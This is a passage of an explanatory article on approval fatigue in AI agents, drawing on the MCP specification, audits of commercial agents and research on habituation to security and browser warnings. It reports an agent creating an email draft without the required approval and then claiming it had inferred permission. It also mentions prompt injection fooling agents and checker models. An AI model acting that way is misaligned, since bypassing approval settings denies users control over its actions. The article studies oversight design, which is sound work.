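# Habituation and approval fatigue: what software permission prompts teach about approving AI agents' actions

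## What is an approval prompt for, and what do habituation and fatigue mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by operating other software. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web or sends messages, and each of these actions is a tool call. Many agents need a person's permission for some tool calls. Before such a call, the software that hosts the model stops and shows an approval prompt, a dialog where a person can allow or refuse the action.

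Approval prompts are a newer kind of permission prompt, a dialog that stops a program until the user allows or refuses an action, such as reading the address book. Phones, browsers and desktop systems have used permission prompts for about two decades. People who see many of them tend to read them less. One cause is habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens; the response partly recovers after a rest. Writers on AI agents more often use the term approval fatigue, which means a decline in care over many approvals, whether from habituation or from several other causes.

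Approval prompts exist because an agent's next action can be wrong in ways that nobody can rule out beforehand. The model may misunderstand the task, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection). The user may also have left something unsaid. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) base much of their case for keeping people involved on this last problem in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. For example, they write that whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a project folder depends on how the user works, which the model can't know unless someone tells it. They add that the same injected text can also fool a second model set to check the first. Their argument shows that users have information the agent lacks, but not that users will apply it when answering their fortieth prompt of the afternoon.

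### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model produces a structured request to use a tool, in this case the command line, with a one-line command that deletes a folder of compiled files and runs the test again. The model cannot run the command itself. The host software receives the request and checks it against its stored settings, which may forbid the command or contain an allow-rule that lets it run without a prompt. Some products also allow anything that stays inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine, without a prompt.

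If no setting determines whether a command may run, the host pauses the agent and shows the user the command, often as raw text, with three choices. "Allow once" runs the command, and the next such request triggers a new prompt. "Always allow" runs it and stores an allow-rule, either for the session or permanently. "Deny" returns a refusal to the model, which may then propose another way to do the same thing. In each case, the model uses the outcome to choose its next step, and the loop repeats.

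Almost every part of the loop varies between products. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, some hosts prompt before every action, others only when a command would leave the sandbox or matches a list of dangerous patterns. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action before approving it. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code. Manus, a general-purpose agent, shows little more than the question of whether to allow the action, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command and, for file changes, the altered lines. Prompts for file edits and plans show the most detail, while prompts for single commands, which users see most often, typically show one line of text. Wang and colleagues write that a routine request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code, but they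 offer this as an illustration and give no count of prompts in real sessions.

### The wording of the Model Context Protocol

The nearest thing to a common rule on approval is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents use tools supplied by outside servers. The current edition was released on July 28, 2026, and the announcement put downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The edition's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that a person who can refuse tool calls "SHOULD" always be involved and that applications "SHOULD" show confirmation prompts. It also says that clients, the components that talk to the servers, should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and should show a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can catch any private data they contain.

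In internet standards, "MUST" in capitals marks an absolute requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason after weighing the consequences. An application that never asks anyone for approval can therefore still conform. The same page uses "MUST" to require that clients treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This matters for approval because a reassuring description in a prompt may come from the party that the prompt should guard against.

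The general overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains a stronger sentence, which states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The sentence appears in a draft of the current edition's overview and in the preceding edition's overview. But its "must" is in lower case, and in both overviews such words are binding only when written in capitals. According to both, the protocol also cannot enforce the principle. Anyone who cites MCP as requiring human approval is relying on this sentence, which does not create a binding requirement.

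The recommendation that a human be able to deny tool calls has hardly changed, while agents have changed a great deal. It was already in Model Context Protocol (2024) in November of that year, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no revision of it. Since a technical change in July 2026, a server can more easily stop in the middle of a tool call to ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation. In Model Context Protocol's announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data. Such questions are more targeted than a prompt before every command, but they also add to the dialogs users see.

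### How common approval is, and how five products ask

Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, together with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems had some form of approval while the agent was running. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may touch, and 14 let them write rules for the agent. The researchers worked from public documents, and one of them coded most of the material while a colleague spot-checked it, so the counts could be off by a system or two. The counts also don't measure what share of an agent's actions reaches a person, which one would have to use the products to find out.

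Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment and, where there were permissions to grant, gave it access to a Gmail account made for the purpose or a folder on the computer. They then had it do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and finally withdrew the permission to see whether the withdrawal worked.

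| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes asked and sometimes went ahead without asking |
| Claude Cowork, desktop agent | Access to a folder, including deletion of files | It asked, but the app offered no way to withdraw a permission from the session that had it |
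| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | It asked before every action that a permission covered |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It worked in a remote browser, Gmail included, with no chance for the user to approve or deny |
| Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent | Prompts, or review by a model for the whole session | It asked by default; the reviewing model was off until the user turned it on |

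The finding about the Claude chatbot is the most troubling for anyone who relies on prompts for protection. The agent created an email draft without asking, even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". When asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from the request. A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but the browser's log was stronger evidence because it contained the tool call with a tag marking it as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. All five products are closed, so they could observe what the agents did but had to infer the mechanism.

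Human approval is the common default among agents, but on some products it is already just one of several settings. Michael and Roesner mention an optional mode in Claude Code in which a model decides every approval. ChatGPT's agent mode gave the user no say over single actions. These examples qualify Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

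### Approval rate and detection rate

Both groups warn of fatigue, but neither observed ordinary users at work. Wang and colleagues state that they have run no user studies, and Michael and Roesner base their warning on earlier research on privacy settings and notifications. Finding out whether approval works requires measuring what reviewers do, but the figure that is easiest to collect does not show whether it works.

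The approval rate is the share of all prompts that users accept. The detection rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. If 2 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are dangerous, is 0.2%. A reviewer who reads everything and refuses only those two has an approval rate of 99.8% and a detection rate of 100%. A reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random approves 97%, which looks more cautious, but on average catches only 3% of the dangerous requests and misses both about 94% of the time. A reviewer who accepts everything catches nothing, yet their log differs from the first reviewer's by only two decisions.

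The arithmetic holds generally. If *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *R* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *R*].

When *b* is 0.002, moving *D* from zero to one shifts the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the variation comes from *R*, and people refuse harmless actions for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their mind or preferring a different fix. Allow-rules distort the approval rate further, because each "always allow" removes a familiar and mostly harmless action from later prompts. The approval rate for the remaining prompts can then fall even though nobody has become more careful. The high approval rates that Anthropic reports for Claude Code could therefore occur whether users review actions well or not at all.

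In the same example, 998 of the 1,000 prompts the reviewer sees are false alarms, meaning warnings, prompts or blocks raised by something harmless. To measure detection, a researcher must know which requests were dangerous, either by planting some or by examining the actions afterwards. At this base rate, a log of 25,000 prompts would contain only about 50 dangerous ones.

### Four causes of a careless yes

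Habituation reduces a user's attention to a prompt before they make any decision. They may intend to read the dialog, look at it, and notice only that it looks familiar. Agents can easily create the conditions for this, because under MCP a request for the weather in New York and a request to run a database query have the same form. A host that displays these requests unchanged will produce dialogs that differ by only a few words. Habituation to one kind of message can also carry over to similar ones, an effect researchers call generalization. The remedies change the prompts themselves, by showing them less often, leaving gaps between them, or making the dangerous ones look different.

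Tiredness comes from the person and the length of the working day. A tired reviewer handles even an unfamiliar prompt badly, so redesigning the dialog does little good. Shorter sessions, breaks and fewer decisions might help, as might passing the review to a colleague who has not spent the day reviewing.

Some users are wide awake and have decided that reading does not pay. Reading is worth its cost when

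*b* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *r* is the chance that reading reveals a danger that is there, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* the cost of reading one prompt. Let reading take 15 seconds. The 1,000 prompts then cost a little over four hours, or about two hours for each danger caught, even if reading never fails. That is a poor bargain if the danger is a deleted folder with a backup, and an excellent one if it is a customer database. Where the raw command means nothing to the user, *r* is close to zero and reading is a waste at any stakes. Exhortation will not move such a person. A host can change the sum by asking less about harmless actions, which raises *b* among the prompts that remain, or by showing text that is quicker to read and reveals more. There is one complication: the user who saves the 15 seconds is often not the person who bears the loss, and a choice that is sensible for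 an employee may be a bad one for the firm.

Trust differs from this calculation because it rests on the agent's record. A user who has approved 300 harmless actions in a row has some reason to be confident, but less than it may seem. If 2 requests in every 1,000 are dangerous, there is still about a 55% chance that a run of 300 will contain none. A clean record on the user's own files is also weak evidence of how the agent will act after reading a web page that an attacker has prepared. Better evidence, such as error rates for the kind of task at hand, can correct misplaced trust. Where the trust is justified, it is sensible to drop the prompt.

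In ordinary use, these four causes increase together. Over a month with a coding agent, a developer sees the same dialog hundreds of times, ends many days tired, learns that reading the dialog is rarely useful, and sees the agent do well. Any of the four could explain a rising approval rate over that month, or a falling detection rate if anyone measured it. Separating them requires experiments that vary one condition at a time. Researchers have made the most progress on repetition, because they can show people the same dialog repeatedly and record where they look.

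## What happens to attention when the same dialog keeps coming back?

Attention to a repeated dialog drops within minutes, partly recovers overnight, and is lower at the end of a week than at the start. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) provide the fullest evidence in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and, in a separate experiment, recorded how 102 students responded to permission warnings on their own phones over three weeks.

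### The theory of the stored model

Vance and colleagues build on a theory that Groves and Thompson published in 1970. When a person first sees a dialog, the brain forms a mental model of it and unconsciously compares later dialogs with that model. If a later dialog is similar, the brain inhibits its response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking closely. If it differs, the response returns, an effect called sensitization. Each match strengthens the model, while time without the dialog lets it fade like other memories. The theory therefore predicts that attention will decline with repetition and partly recover after a break, and that the recoveries will shrink from day to day as the model becomes more stable.

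People may treat a dialog as familiar even when one line has changed, if the layout stays the same. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, only 14% of participants noticed at once that a familiar dialog had new text.

Habituation weakens attention to a repeated dialog, whether or not the person responds to it or is rewarded for responding. It is easy to confuse with habit, in which a cue triggers an action because that action was rewarded before, as when a user clicks "OK" to get back to work. A user who clicks "Allow" within half a second may be showing habituation, habit, or both. To study habituation directly, researchers need a measure of attention that does not depend on the click.

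The brain's response to an image weakens when the image returns, an effect neuroscientists call repetition suppression. They disagree about its cause. One account is that nerve cells that have just responded need time before they can respond fully again. Another is that the brain predicts what will appear and responds less to what it expected. According to Vance and colleagues, recent research points to a mixture of the two. If prediction plays a part, a dialog that always appears at the same point in a task should draw less attention than the same dialog at an unexpected moment.

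### Five days in a scanner

The scanner study used images of 40 computer warnings, including browser malware alerts and antivirus messages. For each participant, the researchers randomly picked 20 to stay the same all week. They made four altered versions of each of the other 20: one with a warning symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled as it appeared and one that zoomed in. Warnings that change appearance between showings are called polymorphic warnings. Participants saw each of the 40 warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time, and pressed a button to rate how severe its content was.

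The researchers mixed the warnings with 100 pictures of ordinary software, 20 of which were new each day. The new pictures helped separate habituation from tiredness, because tiredness also weakens the response to new pictures. The participants also kept up with the task, rating 99.8% of the images.

While the scanner recorded brain activity, an eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point. Within a session, activity fell with each repetition in the visual processing areas on both sides of the brain. Across the five days, it fell in the insula, a region folded deep inside each half of the brain. The eyes followed the same course:

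| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of fixations | 9.10 | 8.08 | 8.09 | 7.71 | 7.35 |
| Mean time spent fixating, in milliseconds | 2,350 | 2,204 | 2,136 | 2,113 | 2,081 |

Fixations fell by 19% over the week, with more than half of that drop between the first day and the second. Looking time fell by 11%. Even on the fifth day, participants spent about two of the three available seconds looking at the image. In this study, habituation meant looking less thoroughly. Nobody stopped looking altogether, although the three-second display and the rating task gave participants little else to do.

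Attention partly recovered between sessions. When a warning returned after a day, participants made on average 0.37 more fixations on it than at its last showing the day before. Fixations fell by about 0.76 over a session of four showings, so the break restored roughly half of the loss. It also restored about a third of the lost looking time. The brain scans showed recovery on days two to four but no significant recovery on day five.

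The theory predicts that recovery shrinks over the week, but this remains uncertain. Looking time clearly supports the prediction and fixation counts support it weakly, but a direct test of the brain data found no trend.

Polymorphic warnings slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the fitted model, participants lost about 0.31 fixations each time a fixed warning reappeared in the same session, and about 0.20 each time a polymorphic one did. Over all 20 showings in the week, they lost about 2.2 fixations with fixed warnings and 1.7 with polymorphic ones. Although the decline was slower, polymorphic warnings drew fewer fixations overall, partly because participants could not fixate on a warning while it was moving. Changing the appearance also did not improve recovery between sessions on any of the three measures, contrary to what Vance and colleagues had expected.

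In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found little sign that warnings resist habituation because they announce a danger. With repetition, the brain's response weakened about as much for warnings as for neutral images, while activity rose in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is more active when the mind wanders.

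Vance and colleagues acknowledge that someone can fixate on a warning fewer times and still respond safely, if they recognize it at a glance and have already decided to obey it. They also write that users may not notice that a warning is new, because the brain's visual areas respond less. The scans alone don't show this, since those areas would also respond less if people simply recognized familiar images more efficiently.

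The setting was artificial too. The participants, aged 19 to 29, lay still in a noisy machine and saw 160 warnings in under half an hour, with nothing to allow or refuse.

The five-day design makes shorter experiments more credible. Most earlier studies of habituation to warnings lasted a single session, so they couldn't show whether a night's rest would undo the effect. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded from the workweek data that single-session studies are a valid stand-in for longer ones. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the rate at which attention declines may differ, because it depends on how closely the warnings follow one another, and a laboratory session shows them in quick succession.

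### Three weeks in an app store

The second experiment measured what people did. The researchers told students at a US university that the study was about how people rank apps. Each weekday for three weeks, the students visited an online app store that offered ten little-known apps in a new category. They had to install three on their own phones and rank them. The researchers had built the store and checked the apps, but they told the students it was independent and said they could not vouch for its safety.

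When a student clicked to download an app, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. These were install-time permissions, which the student had to accept whole or cancel. Some lists were harmless, with items such as changing the wallpaper or setting an alarm. Others contained one of four risky permissions:

- to charge purchases to the student's credit card
- to delete photos
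- to record from the microphone at any time
- to sell web-browsing data

The instructions told students not to download any app that asked for a forbidden permission, and warned that anyone who reviewed too many such apps might lose course credit. Before starting, each student had to pass a quiz on which permissions were forbidden.

The students knew exactly what to look for, and 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings they saw (37%) listed a risky permission. This design therefore rules out two common explanations for a missed warning, that people don't know what is risky and that they rarely see it. Vance and colleagues measured adherence, the share of these risky warnings at which the student canceled the installation. Because the researchers had planted the risky requests, adherence here is a detection rate.

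Of the 134 students who began, the analysis covers only the 102 who took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. For 55 of them, the warning had a fixed appearance, although the text that mattered, the list of permissions, changed from app to app. The other 47 saw polymorphic warnings, whose appearance changed. The researchers designed 16 versions, half of them animated, and showed each student four in random order, then switched to another four after four days.

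Students with fixed warnings and students with polymorphic warnings both began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the fixed group refused 55% and the polymorphic group refused 76%. In a survey at the end, students still recognized the risk, rating their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

### What the fitted model implies, warning by warning

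Vance and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which describes how the odds of refusal change with each warning a student has seen. The odds are the chance that the student refuses a risky app divided by the chance that the student installs it. For fixed warnings, after *n* warnings of any kind, the model gives

log-odds of refusal = 2.082 − 0.027 × *n*,

and the chance of refusal follows as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.082 − 0.027 × *n*)).

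For polymorphic warnings, the starting value is 2.320 and the loss per warning is 0.012. Putting in some values of *n* gives these chances of refusing a risky app:

| Warnings seen so far | Fixed appearance | Polymorphic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 25 | 80% | 88% |
| 50 | 67.5% | 85% |
| 71 | 54% | 81% |

The last row is the number of warnings an average student saw in the 15 weekdays. When the warnings always look the same, each one lowers the odds of refusal by only about 2.7%, too little to notice from one warning to the next. But the reductions compound, so the odds halve about every 26 warnings, or every five or six weekdays at the study's pace.

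The polymorphic column is somewhat too favorable because it includes a slightly higher starting point for that group, a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without that difference, the model's estimate after 71 warnings is 77%, close to the 76% that the students actually reached.

This calculation leaves out the recovery term. The full model adds 0.787 to the log-odds of refusal when a risky warning follows a break of a day or more. After 50 fixed warnings, that would raise the chance of refusal from 67.5% to about 82%, ignoring some small terms that were not statistically significant. A day off would then undo the loss of care from about 29 warnings, but only for the warning right after it. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.414, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 1.6. The result is significant at the 5% level only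 in a one-sided test, which rules out in advance that a break could make people less careful. The scanner study gives better evidence of recovery than the app store does.

The calculation also leaves out differences between students. The conditions in the model, including the number of warnings seen, explain about 10% of the variation in refusals, and lasting differences between students explain more. The figures in the table therefore describe a typical student. A careful student could still be refusing nearly everything in the third week, even if a careless one had stopped refusing in the first.

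Extending the line much further would also be a mistake. The formula gives a refusal rate of under 4% for 200 fixed warnings, but the average student saw only 71, and the data do not show whether the decline continues or levels off.

### The "crying wolf" objection

The apps were safe and the risky permissions were invented, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm. They learned, correctly, that warnings in that store didn't signal real danger. The decline might therefore be a "crying wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding a warning because the danger never comes. People affected this way may still read the whole warning but believe it less, whereas habituation reduces how much of it they take in.

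Vance and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that students in both groups escaped harm, yet those with polymorphic warnings kept refusing most of the risky apps. They add that attention also fell in the scanner study. They conclude that habituation was a key factor in the app store, though other factors may have contributed.

The comparison between the groups supports part of this reply. Students were randomly assigned to one kind of warning, and both groups had the same experience of harmless installations, so lack of harm alone cannot explain the gap of 21 percentage points at the end. But refusals also fell by 11 points among students who saw polymorphic warnings. Habituation, crying wolf, boredom with the task and effort are all possible causes of that drop. Refusing took effort because a student who canceled an installation had to find another app to make up the day's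 three.

Even the 21-point gap has more than one possible explanation. Every student in the polymorphic group reported noticing that the warnings changed, and a warning that flips or swings onto the screen may remind people that someone wants them to read it. In that case, the design worked partly by making the warnings seem important, and that effect could weaken once users learn that harmless requests are animated the same way.

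Crying wolf is unlikely to be the only cause, because attention in the scanner dropped within half an hour among people who had no installation to approve and no reason to expect harm. The two experiments cannot show how much each cause contributed to the fall from 87% to 55%. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the consequences as well as the appearance, so that some students who installed a risky app lost something by it.

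Changing a warning's appearance may bring back a reader's attention, but it gives the reader no reason to believe a warning that has been wrong 50 times. To restore that trust, the designer has to reduce the number of false alarms.

### Habituation that spreads to other messages

The students in the app store saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, but phones show many other messages too. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. These notifications affect how people treat security warnings only if habituation generalizes from one kind of message to another. In that case, every routine notification that looks like a warning adds to people's habituation to real warnings.

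*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, which together demonstrated that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. Warnings that look different from notifications, or that require a different response, such as a slider instead of a button, can reduce the effect. The stored-model theory explains why habituation carries over. If a new warning resembles a familiar notification closely enough, the brain treats it as something already seen, and the response is weak from the first showing.

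This weakens a natural argument for rare warnings, that people don't see them often enough to get used to them. If a dialog that appears twice a year has the same box, typeface and buttons as one that appears 20 times a day, people have in effect been practicing on it all year. An earlier paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), traces the problem to visual consistency, a basic principle of interface design. Giving every dialog the same look helps people find their way around a program, but it also makes a serious warning resemble a routine one. The paper measured the effect on attention, by tracking the mouse cursor, and on whether people obeyed the warning.

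According to the 2025 paper, generalization happens without awareness, so it may affect even people who can tell a security warning from a notification when asked. If so, training users to recognize warnings would leave much of the problem unsolved, and the people who design the dialogs would have to fix it.

An older field experiment suggests that a similar effect occurs with requests for consent. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer people consented when the request was polite, or when the text on the buttons made clear that the decision was voluntary. Research in social psychology had suggested that a polite request would win more agreement.

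Böhme and Köpsell explain this by two opposing effects. Politeness makes people slightly more willing to agree. But most people were not weighing the request at all. They blindly accepted a dialog more readily the more it looked like the software licence agreements they were used to accepting, and a polite, voluntary-sounding dialog looks less like one. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help.

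The experiment was large and involved real users, so it is strong evidence that the form of a dialog affects consent. It is weaker evidence of habituation, because Böhme and Köpsell write only that licence agreements are "presumably" the cause, and they did not vary how many of these a person had seen before. Licence agreements also teach people that refusing usually means doing without the software, so people may click "accept" out of habit because it has always worked, however much attention they pay to the text. The experiment also included no dangerous request, so it measured how often people approved, not how often they noticed a danger. The 2025 experiments bear more directly on habituation, because they include brain imaging and concern warnings that people ought to heed.

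## When do people heed browser warnings and permission requests?

In everyday browsing, people heed most warnings about malicious sites, override many warnings about a site's certificate, and turn down nearly all requests to send them notifications. Repetition alone doesn't explain these differences. People's responses also depend on how often earlier warnings were right and which answer gets them back to what they were doing.

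### From the laboratory to everyday browsing

A browser checks a website's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. If the check fails, someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't tell which, so it shows a warning that the user can override. The share of warnings that users override is the click-through rate.

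The best-known laboratory result comes from Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*. They gave 100 people tasks that involved looking up information online and showed them certificate warnings on the way to their bank's website and a university library's. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, report these click-through rates from the experiment:

| Browser | Bank | Library |
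|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

People were only slightly more careful with their bank's website than with a library catalogue. Changing the warning's design made a bigger difference. Firefox 3 did this by replacing a small dialog with a full page that took several clicks to get past.

Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did outside the laboratory. They counted 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed between late April and early July 2013 to people who shared usage data with the browser makers. The click-through rates were much lower, with one exception:

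| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox and Chrome took their malware and phishing warnings from the same Google list of dangerous sites, and nearly every entry on it was correct. The share of these warnings that users heeded, above 90% in Firefox and around 80% in Chrome, is therefore close to a detection rate. But most certificate warnings are false alarms, so a high click-through rate for them mainly shows that people visited harmless sites.

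Part of the laboratory result was due to the study setting. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 80% of participants using Firefox 3.5 overrode the warning at their bank's site, but 46% of participants said afterwards that they had clicked through because they felt safe in the study or wanted to finish the task. People who role-play with a made-up password also have little to protect. In another experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of all participants overrode a certificate warning, but only 36% of those who logged in to their own bank accounts did so.

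The field data have limits too. The Firefox certificate figure comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions, while Chrome's comes from 16.7 million. Volunteers who share usage data may click through dialogs more readily than other people. The browsers recorded only clicks, so the data can't show whether someone who overrode a warning had read it.

These figures contradict a recent paper on agents, in which Wang and colleagues write that browser users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. They cite a 2022 study that interviewed professional analysts about alarms in companies' security centers and did not measure browser users. The 2009 experiment did find rates of 90% and above for Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. In the 2013 field data, the rate was 70.2% for Chrome and 33.0% for Firefox, and Google has since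 redesigned Chrome's warning.

### Why Chrome users overrode twice as many certificate warnings

Effort doesn't seem to fully explain the differences between browsers. Chrome users overrode more malware and phishing warnings than Firefox users, although doing so took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Overriding a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

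The warnings' appearance probably contributed to the gap. Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and used the word "untrusted" in the title. However, the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different, and the gap for those was much smaller.

Another cause is that Akhawe and Felt's click-through rates exclude certificate warnings that users could not override. Chrome did not allow overrides for some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Warnings without an override made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. People would probably have been careful on those sites. If Chrome users would never have overridden these warnings, the exclusion could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

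Also, when a user overrode a certificate warning, Firefox by default stored the exception permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Suppose someone comes across three sites with faulty certificates, leaves two of them and visits the third five times. In Firefox, they see three warnings and override one, a click-through rate of 33%. In Chrome, they see seven warnings and override five, a rate of 71%. The two rates are almost exactly those in the field data, even though the user made the same choices in both browsers.

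The example shows that the gap could arise even if Chrome users were no less careful. It doesn't prove that memory caused the gap, because Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to such sites. The extra warnings could have raised the rate both by causing the same decision to be counted several times and by making users pay less attention.

### How long should a browser remember an exception?

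*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) tested six policies for how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to proceed past a warning, in a field experiment that ran for several months. At the time, eight major browsers followed four different policies. Repeated warnings about a site the user considers harmless make the browser less credible and protect nobody, but if the browser never warns again, a mistaken decision becomes permanent.

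Different policies for how long to remember an exception produced substantially different behavior. Weinberger and Felt recommended one week, which Chrome adopted in version 45. In later surveys, respondents generally did not know how long Chrome remembered their decisions, so they were choosing "proceed" to reach a page, not to grant a one-week permission.

Click-through rates are a poor way to compare such policies. A longer memory removes repeat warnings on sites a user has already accepted, which are the warnings the user is most likely to override, so the rate falls even if nobody behaves differently. In the example above, a one-week memory would cut Chrome's rate from 71% to 33% if all five visits fell within the week, although the user would still open the same pages.

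When a browser remembers a user's exception for a site, the remaining warnings are more often about something new. But the browser also won't warn the user about a real attack on that site until the exception expires, unless the attack changes the certificate and the browser treats that as a new error. Firefox tied each exception to a particular certificate, so a different certificate for the same site would trigger a new warning.

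### Signs of attention and signs of fatigue

Chrome users' responses to certificate warnings varied with the type of error. They overrode 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer (no authority the browser recognizes had vouched for the certificate), 62.8% when the certificate named a different site, and 57.4% when it had expired. Chrome explained the error in the main text of the warning. Firefox explained it only in a second dialog, after the user had started to make an exception. The type of error made little difference in Firefox, where users confirmed between 80% and 88% of exceptions for each common type. This suggests that some people use information if it reaches them before they decide.

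Users rarely open the extra information that browser warnings offer. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button in 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". But in 21.3% of cases where Firefox users opened the exception dialog, they unticked the box that would have stored the exception permanently, so they had noticed at least one line of the dialog.

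Akhawe and Felt also saw evidence of warning fatigue in Chrome. The untrusted-issuer error was the most common, with 56% of all certificate warnings, and users overrode it most often and most quickly. About half of its click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a wrong name and 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

The comparison is suggestive, but the errors differ in more than frequency. A site with an untrusted issuer usually triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it. An expired certificate is more surprising because it often appears on a site that worked the day before. People may have clicked faster because they recognized a familiar fault on a familiar site. Separating this explanation from habituation would require showing people the same error at different frequencies, as laboratory studies of habituation do.

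Users who overrode a certificate warning also decided faster than those who left. Of those who overrode it, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who left to decide. Such quick decisions leave little time for reading, though someone who has repeatedly seen the same warning at the same address doesn't need to read it again.

Users likely to have more technical skill overrode browser warnings more often. Linux users overrode 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 34.8% of its phishing warnings, while Windows users overrode 7.1% and 8.9%. Overriding the malware warnings could be sensible because little malware targets Linux, but Linux offers no protection against a fake login page. Users of the experimental Chrome version that updates daily overrode 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate among users of the standard version. Using Linux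 or an experimental browser is only a rough sign of skill, and some of these users may have overridden warnings because they were curious about the blocked sites.

People also judge a warning by what they already know about the site. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues report in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users overrode about a fifth of malware warnings on average, but consistently heeded those about sites they had not visited before. Their reactions to warnings about familiar sites were harder to predict, which helps explain why the override rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a domain on Chrome's malware list, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, and visitors who trusted the site often did not believe it. Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed no warning.

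Surveying users directly has produced similar findings. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they met a real warning. Users gave many reasons for heeding or overriding the warning, and these varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from deciding well. They concluded that further progress would require correcting a range of smaller misunderstandings.

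The 2018 survey's result is good evidence against the idea that browser users override every warning on reflex. It is weaker evidence that habituation plays no part, because people can't easily report what they failed to notice. In an early experiment with 22 people, 15 quickly clicked through a certificate warning, and only one participant could later describe its content. Someone who never read a warning may still give a plausible reason for clicking through it, such as trusting the site. The survey also covers browsers whose makers had spent years redesigning warnings and removing needless ones, so its result may not hold for a product that still asks many times an hour.

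### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are often making a sound economic choice. Advice costs everyone time, every day. It helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If a share *p* of users suffers a harm *H* each year, and following the advice lowers that share by Δ*p*, the advice is worth following only if

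cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*.

His main example is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He takes an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and assumes that each victim loses 10 hours sorting out the damage. The average loss per user is then

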